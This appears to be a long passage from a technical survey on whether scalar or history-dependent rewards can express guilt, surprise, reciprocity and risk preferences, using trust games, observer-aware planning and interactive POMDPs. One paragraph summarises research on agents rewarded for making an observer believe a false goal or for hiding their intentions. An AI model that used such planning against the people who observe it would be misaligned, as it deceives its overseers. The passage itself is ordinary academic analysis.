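Continuity also fails for someone who refuses to trade promises for money at any price. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) show that when preferences satisfy the other axioms but not continuity, the reward becomes a list of numbers in order of priority, and the agent consults a later number only to break a tie on all the earlier ones. Such a trustee would first minimise the probability of breaking a promise and would consider money only among policies that tie on that. His objective is still a fixed function of histories, and each entry in the list is linear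 in their distribution. A scalar reward with a large enough penalty for broken promises would rank any finite set of policies as he does. No finite penalty works once he can randomise freely, because he would pay any sum to avoid even a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking a promise, whereas under a finite penalty money outweighs the risk when the chance is small enough.

### Several aims, risk and possibility

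Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examined three families of tasks that people might want to give an agent. They required a reward to rank all policies correctly (standard 2), reasoning that learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in complex environments. Markov rewards can express almost none of these tasks, but rewards that depend on more of the history can express some of the rest.

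The multi-objective tasks rank policies by combining the expected totals of several separate rewards, for example by taking the smallest total or counting how many totals reach a threshold. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards does so. Adding memory to the states does not remove this limit, because the result is still an ordinary Markov problem and the theorem still applies.

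Suppose an agent gives 10 units to either Ann or Ben and wants to maximize the smaller of their expected amounts. Always choosing the same person scores 0, and tossing a fair coin scores 5. No reward on histories can rank the coin toss above both fixed choices, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. But if the agent gives twice and wants to maximize the smaller amount that either person actually receives, a reward on histories can express the goal. It assigns 10 to one gift each and 0 to two gifts to the same person, and the agent only has to record who got the first gift.

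Risk-sensitive tasks divide in the same way. A cautious agent might prefer 5 for certain to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model such caution by applying a concave function, such as a square root, to the total. Skalse and Abate show that Markov rewards cannot reproduce this transformation. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order and γ is at least 0.5, their totals differ only in unit and zero point.

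Memory solves the problem here. If the state includes the running total, the designer can set the reward at each step to the increase in the total's square root. A gain of 5 then earns a reward of 2.24 when the agent has nothing and only 0.93 when it already has 5. The certain option is now worth 2.24 and the gamble half of √11, or 1.66. With discounting, the agent also has to record how many steps have passed. Skalse and Abate mention that their theorem has an exception for tree-shaped environments, where any transformation of the total is possible because each state can be reached in only one way and so already identifies the history. Abel and Ho point to a 2025 paper by Ávila Pires and co-authors that includes such a running total, called "stock", in the state to handle goals like keeping a total within a range.

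A reward on histories can only partly reproduce a penalty on variance. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then adds 0 or 1. Always adding 1 gives an average of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Adding whichever number it did not receive gives exactly 1 every time, which is better if the objective subtracts more than 2 per unit of variance. An agent that records the first number can follow this policy, and a simple reward for reaching a total of exactly 1 makes it optimal. But a reward on histories cannot always reproduce the full ranking of policies. Suppose one policy always ends with 0, another always ends with 10, and a third tosses a fair coin to choose between them. If the objective subtracts 1 per unit of variance, their scores are 0, 10 and 5 − 25 = −20, so the coin toss ranks last. Any reward on histories must instead value the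 coin toss halfway between the other two.

Skalse and Abate's last family, modal tasks, depends on what the agent could do, not just on what it does. Their example is an instruction to always remain able to return to the starting point, even if the agent never does. In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can express this, since the designer can list the states from which return is possible and penalise the rest. No single reward works in every environment, unless the task's dependence on what is possible makes no difference to the ranking. Skalse and Abate consider it unsatisfactory to write a separate list for each environment, because reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments that the designer does not know in detail.

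A longer record of the past does not fix this on its own. In one version of the trust game the truster may stay out, and in another the rules force her to trust. Both can produce the history "trust, grab". A designer who wants to penalise grabbing only when the truster had a choice has to add the truster's available options to the state, because they are part of the game form and the sequence of moves does not reveal them.

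## Another agent's beliefs as part of the state

The rules of the game specify the truster's options but not her expectation q. A designer can still write a fixed reward if the history determines q, or at least how likely each value of q is.

### Beliefs that the history determines

Suppose the truster has watched 20 earlier trustees, of whom 11 shared and 9 grabbed. Nine of those who shared and one of those who grabbed had promised to share. If a new trustee promises to share, she compares him with the ten who promised. Nine of them shared, so q = 0.9. If he stays silent, she compares him with the ten who made no promise. Two of them shared, so q = 0.2.

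Let B(h) be the belief she holds after history h. A designer who knows B can put B(h) in place of q in the guilt formula, so that grabbing is worth 14 − 10θ · B(h). With θ = 1, this comes to 5 after a promise and 12 after silence, the same two numbers as in the promise-based reward. The method works for any utility u(h, b) that depends on the history and on another agent's belief b:

R(h) = u(h, B(h))

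R is a history-dependent reward that equals the original utility in every history, so it ranks policies the same way and meets standard 2. This holds only if the history includes everything that influenced the truster's belief and B stays the same.

The new reward also reproduces an unattractive feature of simple guilt, which is that each grab lowers the truster's expectation and so reduces the trustee's guilt about the next one. Suppose an experimenter requires the truster to trust in each of three games. Her expectation starts at 0.5 and then follows the trustee's record, with q = (times he has shared + 1) / (games played + 2). His guilt in each game depends on q at the start of that game, and θ is 1. In a single game he would share, because sharing is worth 10 and grabbing is worth 9. Over three games he would grab every time, because that is worth 9 + 10.67 + 11.5 = 31.17, while sharing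 every time is worth 30. An agent with the reward R(h) would also grab every time. An agent with a fixed penalty of 5 per grab would always share, because every grab would be worth 9.

### Observer-aware planning

*A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) builds a planning framework on this kind of substitution. An observer-aware Markov decision process has the usual states and actions, plus a set of types that the agent might have, such as possible goals. A function B gives the probabilities that an observer assigns to the types after each history. The reward depends on the state, the action and the observer's belief. The trust game fits this format if the two types are "would share" and "would grab". Such a reward is a special case of the non-Markovian rewards that Bacchus and colleagues studied.

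For B, the paper mostly uses a model from psychology. The observer assumes that the agent usually chooses actions that serve its goal but sometimes makes mistakes, and the observer updates its belief by Bayes' rule. In one maze, the agent may be heading for goal A or goal B. Under the observer's model, an agent at the starting point moves south with probability about 0.08 if its goal is A and 0.05 if its goal is B. If the observer thought the two goals equally likely and then sees the agent move south, it gives A a probability of 0.08 / 0.13, or about 0.62. An agent whose reward rises with the observer's belief in its true goal therefore detours south on its way to A.

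In the same framework, an agent rewarded for the observer's belief in a false goal deceives the observer, and an agent rewarded for the observer's uncertainty hides its intentions. These rewards can be nonlinear in the observer's belief, but a policy's value is still linear in the distribution over histories that it produces.

Most observer models the paper cites assume that the agent doesn't know anyone is watching. Miura and Zilberstein warn that this assumption can fail when the agent tries to deceive. If an agent walks towards Y to hide that it wants X, an observer who suspects a trick may infer that it wants X. The designer can write a B that accounts for this suspicion, but still has to fix it in advance.

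A later paper, *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024), adds messages. At each step the agent acts and may also send a message, sometimes with a penalty, and the observer's belief depends on both. In one version the observer thinks that the agent sends a correct message with probability α, an incorrect one with probability ε, and otherwise none. With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, a promise to share would raise an undecided truster's q from 0.5 to 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. In one of the paper's examples, a robot that sorts rubbish sometimes drops an item in the wrong bin. A person watching cannot tell a slip from a misunderstanding, so the robot may accept a penalty to announce which bin it is aiming for.

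With a Bayesian observer, the next belief depends only on the current belief and the latest events, so the state can contain the belief instead of the whole history. Planning is still hard, because beliefs are continuous and many can arise. The 2021 paper proves that finding the best policy over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, and all known exact methods for such problems can take exponential time. In its experiments, an exact search failed to solve some of the small test problems within an hour and 2 GB of memory. A method that samples possible futures improved on the plan that ignores the observer in every problem but one, where that plan was already the best. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) adds approximate methods with theoretical guarantees, and *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025)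 extends the framework beyond fully observable settings.

### Private beliefs with known probabilities

A truster may have heard things about trustees that this trustee doesn't know. Suppose that q is either 0.2 or 0.9 and the trustee can't see which. q is 0.9 with probability 0.8 after a promise and 0.2 after silence. With θ = 1, the trustee can average over the two values.

| Before she trusts | Average q | Expected guilt from grabbing | Grabbing is worth | His choice |
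|---|---|---|---|---|
| He promises | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 | 7.6 | 6.4 | shares |
| He is silent | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34 | 3.4 | 10.6 | grabs |

A designer can do the same averaging in advance and charge the agent 7.6 for grabbing after a promise and 3.4 for grabbing after silence. In general, the reward is

R(h) = Σ P(b | h) · u(h, b)

where the sum runs over the beliefs b that the other agent might hold. Every policy has the same expected value under R as under the original utility, provided that P(b | h) is the same for every policy. This condition fails if the truster can predict the trustee's actual policy, for instance because she has read his program.

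The charges are right only while the probabilities stay the same. The trustee is indifferent between sharing and grabbing when the average q is 0.4, which happens when a high q has probability 2/7, or about 0.29. If the probability of a high q after silence rises from 0.2 to 0.3, expected guilt rises to 4.1 and the guilty trustee starts to share, but the agent with the old charges continues to grab.

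The designer also has to use the probabilities that hold after the whole history, including the truster's decision to trust. The table assumes that her decision carries no information about q. Suppose instead that trusters with q = 0.9 always trust, while those with q = 0.2 trust only half the time. After silence, the two kinds trust him in the ratio 0.2 to 0.4, so a truster who trusts has q = 0.9 with probability 1/3. The average q is then 0.43 and grabbing is worth 9.67, so the trustee shares even though he promised nothing.

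In the trust game, guilt is linear in q, so the designer can average q first and then calculate guilt. The taxi passenger's guilt is not linear in what the driver expects, so averaging first can give the wrong result. The designer has to calculate the passenger's guilt for each possible expectation and then average.

### Interactive POMDPs

So far the designer has had to supply B(h) or the probabilities P(b | h). An agent can also calculate them using a model of its co-player. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) presents a general method for doing this.

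They start from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the state and instead keeps a probability for each possible state. In their example, a tiger is behind one door and a prize is behind another. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. When the agent listens, it hears a growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. With one step left, opening a door is better than listening only if the agent is more than 90 per cent sure where the prize is.

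An ordinary POMDP can represent a second agent at the doors only as random noise. An interactive POMDP uses an interactive state, which combines the physical state with a model of the other agent. The model may be as simple as "picks every action with equal probability", or it may describe that agent's preferences and beliefs and assume that the agent acts rationally on them. No agent can directly see or change another's model, so a trustee can change a truster's belief only by doing something that she observes.

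The reward is a function of the interactive state and the agents' actions. It can therefore depend on the other agent's beliefs, although Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi expected that usually only the physical state would matter. Simple guilt in the trust game becomes

R(is, share) = 10

R(is, grab) = 14 − 10θ · q(is)

In q(*is*), *is* stands for the interactive state after the truster has trusted the trustee. To find q(*is*), the designer multiplies the truster's probability for each model of the trustee she considers possible by the probability of sharing under that model, then adds the products.

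In longer games, the designer also has to copy the truster's initial expectation into the interactive state at the start. Simple guilt compares her payoff with that expectation, while the model contains her current beliefs. If she found out just before the end that the other player was about to grab, her current expectation would be 0, and a reward based on it would include no guilt.

The agent does not see the interactive state. It keeps a probability for each one and updates these probabilities in two steps:

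1. Prediction. For each interactive state it considers possible, the agent works out what the other agent would do, how the physical state would change, what the other agent would observe, and what the other agent would then believe.
2. Correction. The agent multiplies each predicted probability by the probability of what it has itself observed, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

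Suppose two agents listen at the tiger's doors. The first has no idea where the tiger is and knows that the second doesn't either. The first agent predicts that the second will listen and, after one growl, assign a probability of 0.85 or 0.15 to the tiger being behind the left door. The first agent then hears a growl from the left, and no creak to suggest that the second has opened a door.

| Tiger is behind | Second agent's probability for left | After prediction | After correction |
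|---|---|---|---|
| left door | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| left door | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| right door | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| right door | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

The first agent now thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the tiger is on the left, and a 74.5 per cent chance that the second agent also thinks the left is more likely.

The same steps apply to a trustee who promises by email. Suppose the truster reads the email with probability 0.8, and q is 0.9 if she reads it and 0.2 if she doesn't. Prediction gives an expected guilt of 7.6, as before. Suppose half of those who read such emails reply, and nobody else does. If she replies, he knows that q is 0.9, and his guilt from grabbing would be 9. If she trusts him without replying, the probability that she read the promise falls to 2/3, and expected guilt falls to about 6.7.

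Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that these probabilities summarise everything relevant in the agent's past observations. The expected reward for an action is therefore a function of the agent's history, as in the averaging formula, except that the agent now calculates P(b | h) itself. The calculation uses the agent's past actions and observations and a starting set of models that the designer chose, but not the agent's actual policy.

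In the tiger game, the reward depends only on the tiger and the doors, so the other agent's beliefs matter only for predicting its actions. Modeling those beliefs still helps. An agent that treats the other as noise always expects it to listen with probability 0.8 and open each door with probability 0.1. In one situation with two steps left, an agent that models the other's beliefs expects it to listen with probability 0.966, and can rely more on the growls it hears.

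### Where the nesting stops

The truster's model includes her beliefs about the trustee, who in turn has beliefs about her, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this nesting at a chosen level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats the other agent's actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent has beliefs about models up to level 1, and so on. A guilty trustee needs level 2 because he must have a belief about the truster's explicit expectation of him, which is itself a level-1 belief.

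The trustee models a truster who predicts a simpler trustee than the one doing the modelling, so no agent has to contain a full model of itself. Without this limit, a perfectly rational agent would have to model the other agent's model of it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the resulting impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem.

The drawback is that q may be wrong, because it is a prediction about the simpler trustee. For example, the real trustee might be at level 2, and the designer would have to decide how the simplest modelled trustee behaves.

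| Simplest modelled trustee | q in the reward | Real trustee, θ = 0.5 | Real trustee, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always grabs | 0 | grabs | grabs |
| Chooses at random | 0.5 | grabs (worth 11.5) | shares (grabbing is worth 9) |
| Always shares | 1 | shares (grabbing is worth 9) | shares (grabbing is worth 4) |

With θ = 0.5 and a random trustee at the bottom level, the agent grabs. But if the actual truster is certain that he will share, grabbing leaves her 10 short of the payoff she expected, and a trustee who knew this would share. In that case, the agent applies the guilt formula correctly but misjudges what she expects.

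Adding levels does not necessarily correct the error. Suppose θ = 1 and every agent is certain that the other is exactly one level below it. If the lowest-level trustee grabs, q is 0 at every level and every trustee grabs. If the lowest-level trustee chooses at random, q starts at 0.5, the level-2 trustee shares, and q is 1 at all later levels. Both outcomes are equilibria of the psychological game, and the choice of the lowest-level model determines which one the agent reaches.

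The first row has a further difficulty. A sensible, self-interested truster with q = 0 would stay out, so if he considers only such trusters, her trust has probability zero and the correction step would divide by zero. So he also has to consider at least one kind of truster who would trust, such as one who chooses at random.

### The cost of modelling a co-player

If an agent considers M models at each level, solving a level-l problem requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that means about 100 POMDPs at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Solving even one POMDP is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is limited, and no algorithm can solve every case when it is unlimited.

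Miura and Zilberstein show that the problem reduces to the easier observer-aware one under five conditions: the observer does not act, the agent knows how the observer interprets behaviour, both see the physical state, the observer sees the agent's actions, and the reward has the observer-aware form. The agent then knows the observer's belief at every step. A truster violates the first condition because she decides whether to trust, but a designer who needs only the trustee's final choice can start the problem after her decision.

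When these conditions fail, the agent can use approximations. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) represents the agent's beliefs by a sample of interactive states and samples again at each lower level of nested beliefs. This makes the beliefs more manageable but does not reduce the number of possible policies. *ToMCAT* (2025) describes a neural network, I-POMDP-Net, that combines beliefs about other agents' models with an approximate planner. ToMCAT itself learns from a large record of team behaviour instead of explicitly solving an interactive POMDP. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) searches a tree that alternates between the policies and expected observations of two agents.

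Other systems use interactive states to infer what people believe. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) treats what people say and do as choices that depend on their beliefs and goals, so an observer can learn from both. *AutoToM* (2025) applies the same idea to more deeply nested beliefs. A designer could use such a system to estimate q from a conversation, but would still need to write the guilt term that turns q into a reward.

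### Learning agents with guilt

*Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) adds simple guilt to learning agents without solving an interactive POMDP. The agents play versions of the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. In one version, each agent gets 4 if they catch the stag together and 2 if both catch hares. If only one catches a hare, that agent gets 3 and the other gets 0.

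Each agent keeps two probabilities: that its partner will cooperate, and that the partner expects it to cooperate. The second is a single number standing for a second-order belief. From both, the agent calculates φ (phi), the payoff it thinks its partner expected. It then learns from a shaped reward, meaning the original reward plus an extra term:

own payoff − θ · max(φ − partner's payoff, 0)

Suppose the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7. Then φ = 0.42 × 4 + 0.28 × 3 + 0.18 × 0 + 0.12 × 2 = 2.76. If both agents catch hares, the partner gets 2, and the shaped reward is 2 − 0.76θ. If the agent hunts the stag while its partner takes a hare, the agent gets 0 but has no guilt penalty, because the partner gets 3. With θ above about 2.63, the agent prefers to hunt the stag even if its partner does not.

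Nguyen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If φ is above what each agent gets when both hunt hares, and θ is large enough, hunting the stag together becomes the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises. The proof holds φ fixed, whereas a psychological equilibrium requires correct beliefs. If both agents are certain that both will hunt hares, each expects 2 and gets 2, so neither feels guilt, however large θ is. Hunting hares therefore remains a psychological equilibrium. Nguyen and colleagues note that agents who start with such low expectations have to raise them during training.

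The experiments tested this in a one-step game with payoffs of 40, 30, 20 and 0. The agents had θ = 200, so disappointing a partner by a single point outweighed any material gain. After 500 steps, agents that updated their estimate of the partner's expectation cooperated more than guilt-averse agents that did not, especially when both started out unlikely to cooperate.

In a 4 × 4 grid world, selfish learners that started near the hares soon learned to catch hares alone. Agents that disliked unequal payoffs learned to hunt the stag. Guilt-averse agents learned this faster, and guilt-averse agents that also updated their estimates were faster still. When the agents started near the stag, these last three kinds did about equally well. Nguyen and colleagues also added guilt to an existing method in a 10 × 10 world where killing a beast earned 300 and collecting a treasure earned 10. The agents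 with guilt learned sooner to attack the beast together.

These agents use the substitution method with an estimate in place of the true belief. Fixed rules update the two probabilities after each episode, when both agents learn who cooperated. The shaped reward is therefore a fixed function of the whole training history, though not of a single episode. It also depends on the agent's estimate of what its partner expected, so a poor estimate can produce a guilt penalty even when the partner expected nothing.

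The guilt weight θ = 200 was not based on human behaviour. A successor paper, *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026), instead derives θ from a published measurement of interpersonal guilt. It reports that the scale of the weight improves the match with people's choices in the Social Lottery environment. Calibration sets θ, but a designer who wants simple guilt still has to estimate the co-player's expectation.

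Some models of trust games instead use "guilt" to mean a dislike of being ahead of the other player. If each unit of advantage lowers the trustee's utility by α, grabbing is worth 14 − 14α, because he gets 14 and she gets nothing. He shares if α is above 2/7, whatever she expected. This motive depends only on payoffs, so an ordinary fixed reward can express it, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that it needs no theory of mind. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) uses the word in another sense, for a state that makes an agent change its behaviour and punish itself once it passes a threshold, which lowers the agent's payoff. If that guilt builds up only from the agent's own past actions, a counter in the state is enough to reproduce it.

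## Beliefs that depend on the agent's own policy

The methods for replacing q all assumed that the truster's belief does not depend on which policy produced the history. This assumption fails if she has read the trustee's program. Her q is then a policy-dependent belief, because she may expect different behavior from two trustees with identical records.

Economists studied a version of this problem long before anyone wrote trustees as programs. In equilibrium, players' beliefs match actual behaviour, so a different equilibrium strategy means different expectations about what the player will do. Two classic arguments use this to show that no change to the payoffs of outcomes can reproduce certain motives.

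### The surprise gift

Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti gave the older argument in 1989, using a sender who likes to surprise the recipient of her gift. In a simple version, she sends either flowers or chocolates. The recipient makes no choice, but he assigns probability b to flowers. The sender's utility is the probability he assigned to the gift she did not send, so she gets 1 − b from sending flowers and b from sending chocolates.

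If he is certain of flowers, chocolates are worth 1 and flowers are worth nothing, so she sends chocolates and his belief is wrong. Likewise, if he is certain of chocolates, she sends flowers. A psychological equilibrium requires a correct belief and a best reply to it, so he can't be certain of either gift in equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, b = 1/2 and she sends each gift with probability 1/2.

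An ordinary finite game with one active player always has an equilibrium in which the player doesn't randomise, because a random mixture of strategies never has a higher expected reward than the best strategy in it. If a designer gives flowers and chocolates the same reward, tossing a coin between them is optimal, but so is sending either gift for certain, so no pair of rewards makes the coin toss the only equilibrium.

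This argument rules out standard 4 (the same equilibria) and therefore also standard 3 (the same best reply to every belief). Standard 1 can still be met, because a reward for chocolates is enough when b is 0.9. Standard 2 can also be met as long as beliefs follow a rule based on the history. For example, if the recipient always expects last year's gift, the designer can record that gift and reward the sender for choosing the other one. The argument assumes that the designer changes only the sender's rewards, so it does not cover constructions that give the recipient a move, such as reporting what he expects.

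Battigalli and Dufwenberg show in their survey that reciprocity can have the same effect as a taste for surprise. In their example, player 1 can leave player 2 with 5 or reach for more. If he reaches, player 2 either takes (9 for her, 1 for him) or gives (1 for her, 9 for him). If he expects her to take, reaching looks kind because he thinks it will bring her 9, and she would like to return the kindness by giving. If he expects her to give, reaching looks like an attempt to leave her with 1, and she would rather take.

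In their formula, with a reciprocity weight of 1, if he is certain she will take, giving is worth 9 to her and taking is worth 1. If he is certain she will give, giving is worth −7 and taking is worth 17. She therefore wants to do the opposite of what he is certain she will do, so the game has no equilibrium in which her plan is deterministic. Traditional finite games in which everyone sees every move always have an equilibrium in deterministic plans.

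Surprise does not always rule out a predictable equilibrium. In *Gift giving with emotions*, Ruffle modelled surprise together with disappointment, embarrassment and pride. His model may have an equilibrium with a gift, an equilibrium without one, or only an equilibrium in which someone randomises, depending on beliefs and the cost of the gift.

### Rabin's two equilibria

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, reached a similar conclusion from the two opera-and-boxing equilibria described under standard 4, in which neither player randomises. If both players go to the opera, player 1 gets 2X and player 2 gets X, where X sets the size of the stakes. These payoffs are swapped if both go to the boxing match, and both players get 0 if they go to different events.

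Player 1's utility is

his material payoff + k₂ · (1 + k₁)

Here k₂ is how kind he thinks player 2 is being to him, and k₁ is how kind he is being to her. In the cases below, kindness is 0 when a player gives the other a fair payoff and −1 when they give the worst available one. Player 2 goes to the boxing match in both rows of the table, and X is 0.4.

| What player 1 thinks player 2 expects him to choose | Her kindness, k₂ | Boxing is worth | Opera is worth |
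|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Opera | −1 | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 | 0 |

In the first row, player 2 goes where she expects to find player 1, so he has no grievance and joins her. In the second row, he thinks she expects him at the opera and is staying away even though this lowers her own payoff. He then prefers the opera, because going there denies her the payoff from his company. She reasons the same way about him, so both situations are equilibria.

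Player 2's action is the same in both rows, so no fixed reward can give player 1 both preferences.

The argument holds only when the stakes are low. With X = 2, boxing is worth 1 to player 1 even in the second row, and the hostile equilibrium disappears. The preferences also have to be strict. If a designer makes boxing and the opera equally rewarding for player 1 when player 2 is at boxing, both equilibria remain, but there are also others in which player 1 randomises while player 2 keeps choosing boxing. These are not equilibria under Rabin's utilities with X = 0.4.

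Player 2 must also do the same thing in both equilibria. Rabin shows that at low stakes, two players in a prisoner's dilemma may both cooperate or both defect, and that a constant concern for the other's payoff cannot explain this. A fixed reward can explain it, because the reward can depend on the partner's action, which differs between the two cases.

Rabin's argument, like the gift argument, shows that standards 3 and 4 cannot be met. A designer can still reproduce either equilibrium alone. If a telephone quarrel makes the players expect hostility, the designer can also meet standard 2 by recording the quarrel and changing the rewards after it. Standard 5 fails when expectations change and nothing in the record shows it.

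### Holding beliefs fixed or letting them move

In both arguments, a player who considers a deviation takes the other person's belief as settled. Let p be the probability that the sender chooses flowers. Her expected utility is

U(p, b) = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)b

For any given b, this is linear in p. At b = 1/2 it is constant, so every p is worth 1/2 and the sender has no reason to prefer tossing a fair coin. In equilibrium she tosses one only because the recipient's belief would otherwise be wrong.

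Now suppose the recipient can predict her policy, perhaps because she has published the program that chooses the gift. Whenever she changes p, b changes with it. She is then choosing under commitment, and putting b = p into the formula gives

V(p) = 2p(1 − p)

| Probability of flowers, p | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(p) | 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 |

The value peaks at p = 1/2, and she now strictly prefers the coin toss. Any fixed reward gives an expected value of p · R(flowers) + (1 − p) · R(chocolates), which is a straight line in p. If the line is equally high at p = 0 and p = 1, it is flat, so the coin toss has the same value as either gift. Standard 2 therefore fails when the rule for beliefs is "expect whatever the policy is". Standard 1 is still met, but only because the coin toss ties with both gifts.

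A longer history does not help, because expected reward is linear in the distribution over histories. The sender violates the independence axiom used by Bowling and colleagues. She finds flowers for certain and chocolates for certain equally good but prefers a mixture of the two, while the axiom implies that the mixture is no better than either.

In this example, fixed beliefs and commitment happen to lead to the same coin toss. The results differ if flowers have another advantage, such as saving the sender 0.4. With beliefs fixed, she is willing to randomise only when 1 − b + 0.4 = b, so the equilibrium has p = b = 0.7 and is worth 0.70 to her. Under commitment she maximises 2p(1 − p) + 0.4p, which gives p = 0.6 and a value of 0.72. She would be better off if the recipient expected flowers with probability 0.6, but privately switching to p = 0.6 would leave b at 0.7 and her value at 0.70.

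Commitment makes a larger difference to the guilty trustee. Let θ be 1, and suppose an experimenter forces the truster to trust. If she predicts his policy correctly, q is the probability that he shares, and his expected utility is

10q + (1 − q)(14 − 10q) = 14 − 14q + 10q²

This is 14 at q = 0, falls to 9.1 at q = 0.7 and rises to 10 at q = 1. The trustee does best by always grabbing and letting everyone know it, because then nobody expects him to share. If q were fixed at 1, he would share, since sharing is worth 10 and grabbing only 4. If the truster can stay out, she does so when q is below 0.5, which leaves him with 5, so his best commitment is to always share.

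Whether beliefs should change with the policy depends on the situation, not on the player's tastes. A related dispute arises in Newcomb's problem, where a person may take a closed box or that box and another one, after an algorithm has deduced her choice and filled the boxes accordingly. Game theory appears to recommend both answers. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) show that the two recommendations depend on different assumptions about the probabilistic relation between the choice and the prediction. Similarly, a sender with a private plan and a sender with a published program face different problems, even if they enjoy surprise equally. When observers learn from experience, their beliefs may stay fixed for one gift but change over many.

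As Rabin notes, a probability of one half can also mean either that the sender tosses a coin or that other people are unsure what she will do. If half the senders in a town always give flowers, half always give chocolates, and recipients cannot tell the two kinds of sender apart, every gift causes a surprise of 1/2, although nobody randomises. If recipients could read each sender's program, none of these gifts would surprise them.

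### Recording the policy in the state

One objection is that if the sender's value depends on p, the designer could augment the state with p and give a reward of 1 − p for flowers and p for chocolates. These rewards are a fixed function of the augmented history, and a sender who follows the recorded p receives an average reward of 2p(1 − p).

But the rewards do not make her follow it. Suppose the designer writes down 0.5. Every gift then earns 0.5, so an agent that always sends flowers earns as much as one that tosses a coin, even though a recipient who predicts the first agent's policy is never surprised. The result is worse if the agent writes down the number itself, because it can record p = 1, send chocolates and earn 1 every time, even when the recipient has read the program and expects chocolates.

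A device could ensure that the gift is drawn with the recorded probability. The agent sets a dial to p, and the device chooses flowers with probability p. The setting is then an event in the history, so the designer can reward it with 2p(1 − p). This works if the recipient sees the dial. If he ignores it and always expects flowers with probability 0.9, setting the dial to 0 would surprise him most, but the reward is still highest at 0.5.

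The agent can also randomise over settings, for example by setting the dial to 0 half the time and to 1 the other half. The recorded reward is then 0 each time. That is correct for a recipient who sees the dial, but one who knows only how often the agent uses each setting gives each gift probability 1/2 and is surprised by whichever he receives. The reward is still linear, but in the distribution over dial settings. The recorded p must therefore be the policy that actually runs, including all randomness hidden from the recipient, and must match the policy he predicts.

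A designer might instead recompute p from the program after each round of training and adjust the payments. This keeps the record accurate, but the same gift then earns different amounts under different policies, so the payments are no longer a history-dependent reward.

Past frequencies can replace p only when the recipient also bases his belief on them. Suppose his b is (flowers so far + 1) / (gifts so far + 2). A sender who alternates between flowers and chocolates, starting with flowers, surprises him by at least 1/2 every time, and a reward that uses the same counts gives exactly this surprise. But a recipient who has read the sender's program knows each gift in advance, so the same sequence of gifts doesn't surprise him.

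### Convex Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning has a literature on objectives that are not linear in the policy. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies one large class of them. It represents a policy by its occupancy measure d, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state. Under a Markov reward, a policy's value is linear in d. In a convex Markov decision process, the agent instead minimises a convex function f(d), meaning one whose graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. Examples include matching how often an expert takes each action in each state, and exploring as evenly as possible.

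Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some of these problems, no stationary reward (one that stays the same over time) has the same optimal policies. Every stationary reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but some convex objectives do not. For example, an agent that explores by spreading its actions as evenly as possible may have to randomise.

The gift argument uses the same fact about deterministic optima. Applying the result to psychological games is an inference that assumes the recipient's belief equals the sender's policy. Under that assumption, the sender minimises −2p(1 − p), a convex function, so her problem is a single-state convex Markov decision process.

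The paper's title refers to rewards that change during learning. Zahavy and colleagues turn the problem into a game between two algorithms:

1. One algorithm sets a reward for each action, based on the policies so far.
2. The other algorithm finds a policy that does well under that reward.
3. After many rounds, the average of the occupancy measures approaches an optimal one, and the agent can recover a single randomised policy from it.

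In one variant, the reward for an action is minus the slope of f at the average of the earlier policies. For the gift, this amounts to a reward of 2(1 − p̄) for flowers and 2p̄ for chocolates, where p̄ is the average probability of flowers so far. Suppose the agent begins with flowers and breaks ties by choosing flowers.

| Round | p̄ before the round | Reward for flowers | Reward for chocolates | Choice |
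|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | – | – | flowers |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | chocolates |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | flowers |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | chocolates |

Every policy in the sequence is deterministic, but their average approaches one half. The rewards are twice the surprise that each gift would cause a recipient who expected p̄. The surprise is doubled because a change in p alters both the gift and the expectation under commitment, whereas it alters only the gift when beliefs are fixed. In this example, the two effects are equally large. If flowers again save the sender 0.4, the algorithm doubles the surprise but not the saving, so its average approaches the commitment solution, p = 0.6. If it counted the surprise only once, p̄ would approach 0.7, the equilibrium with fixed beliefs.

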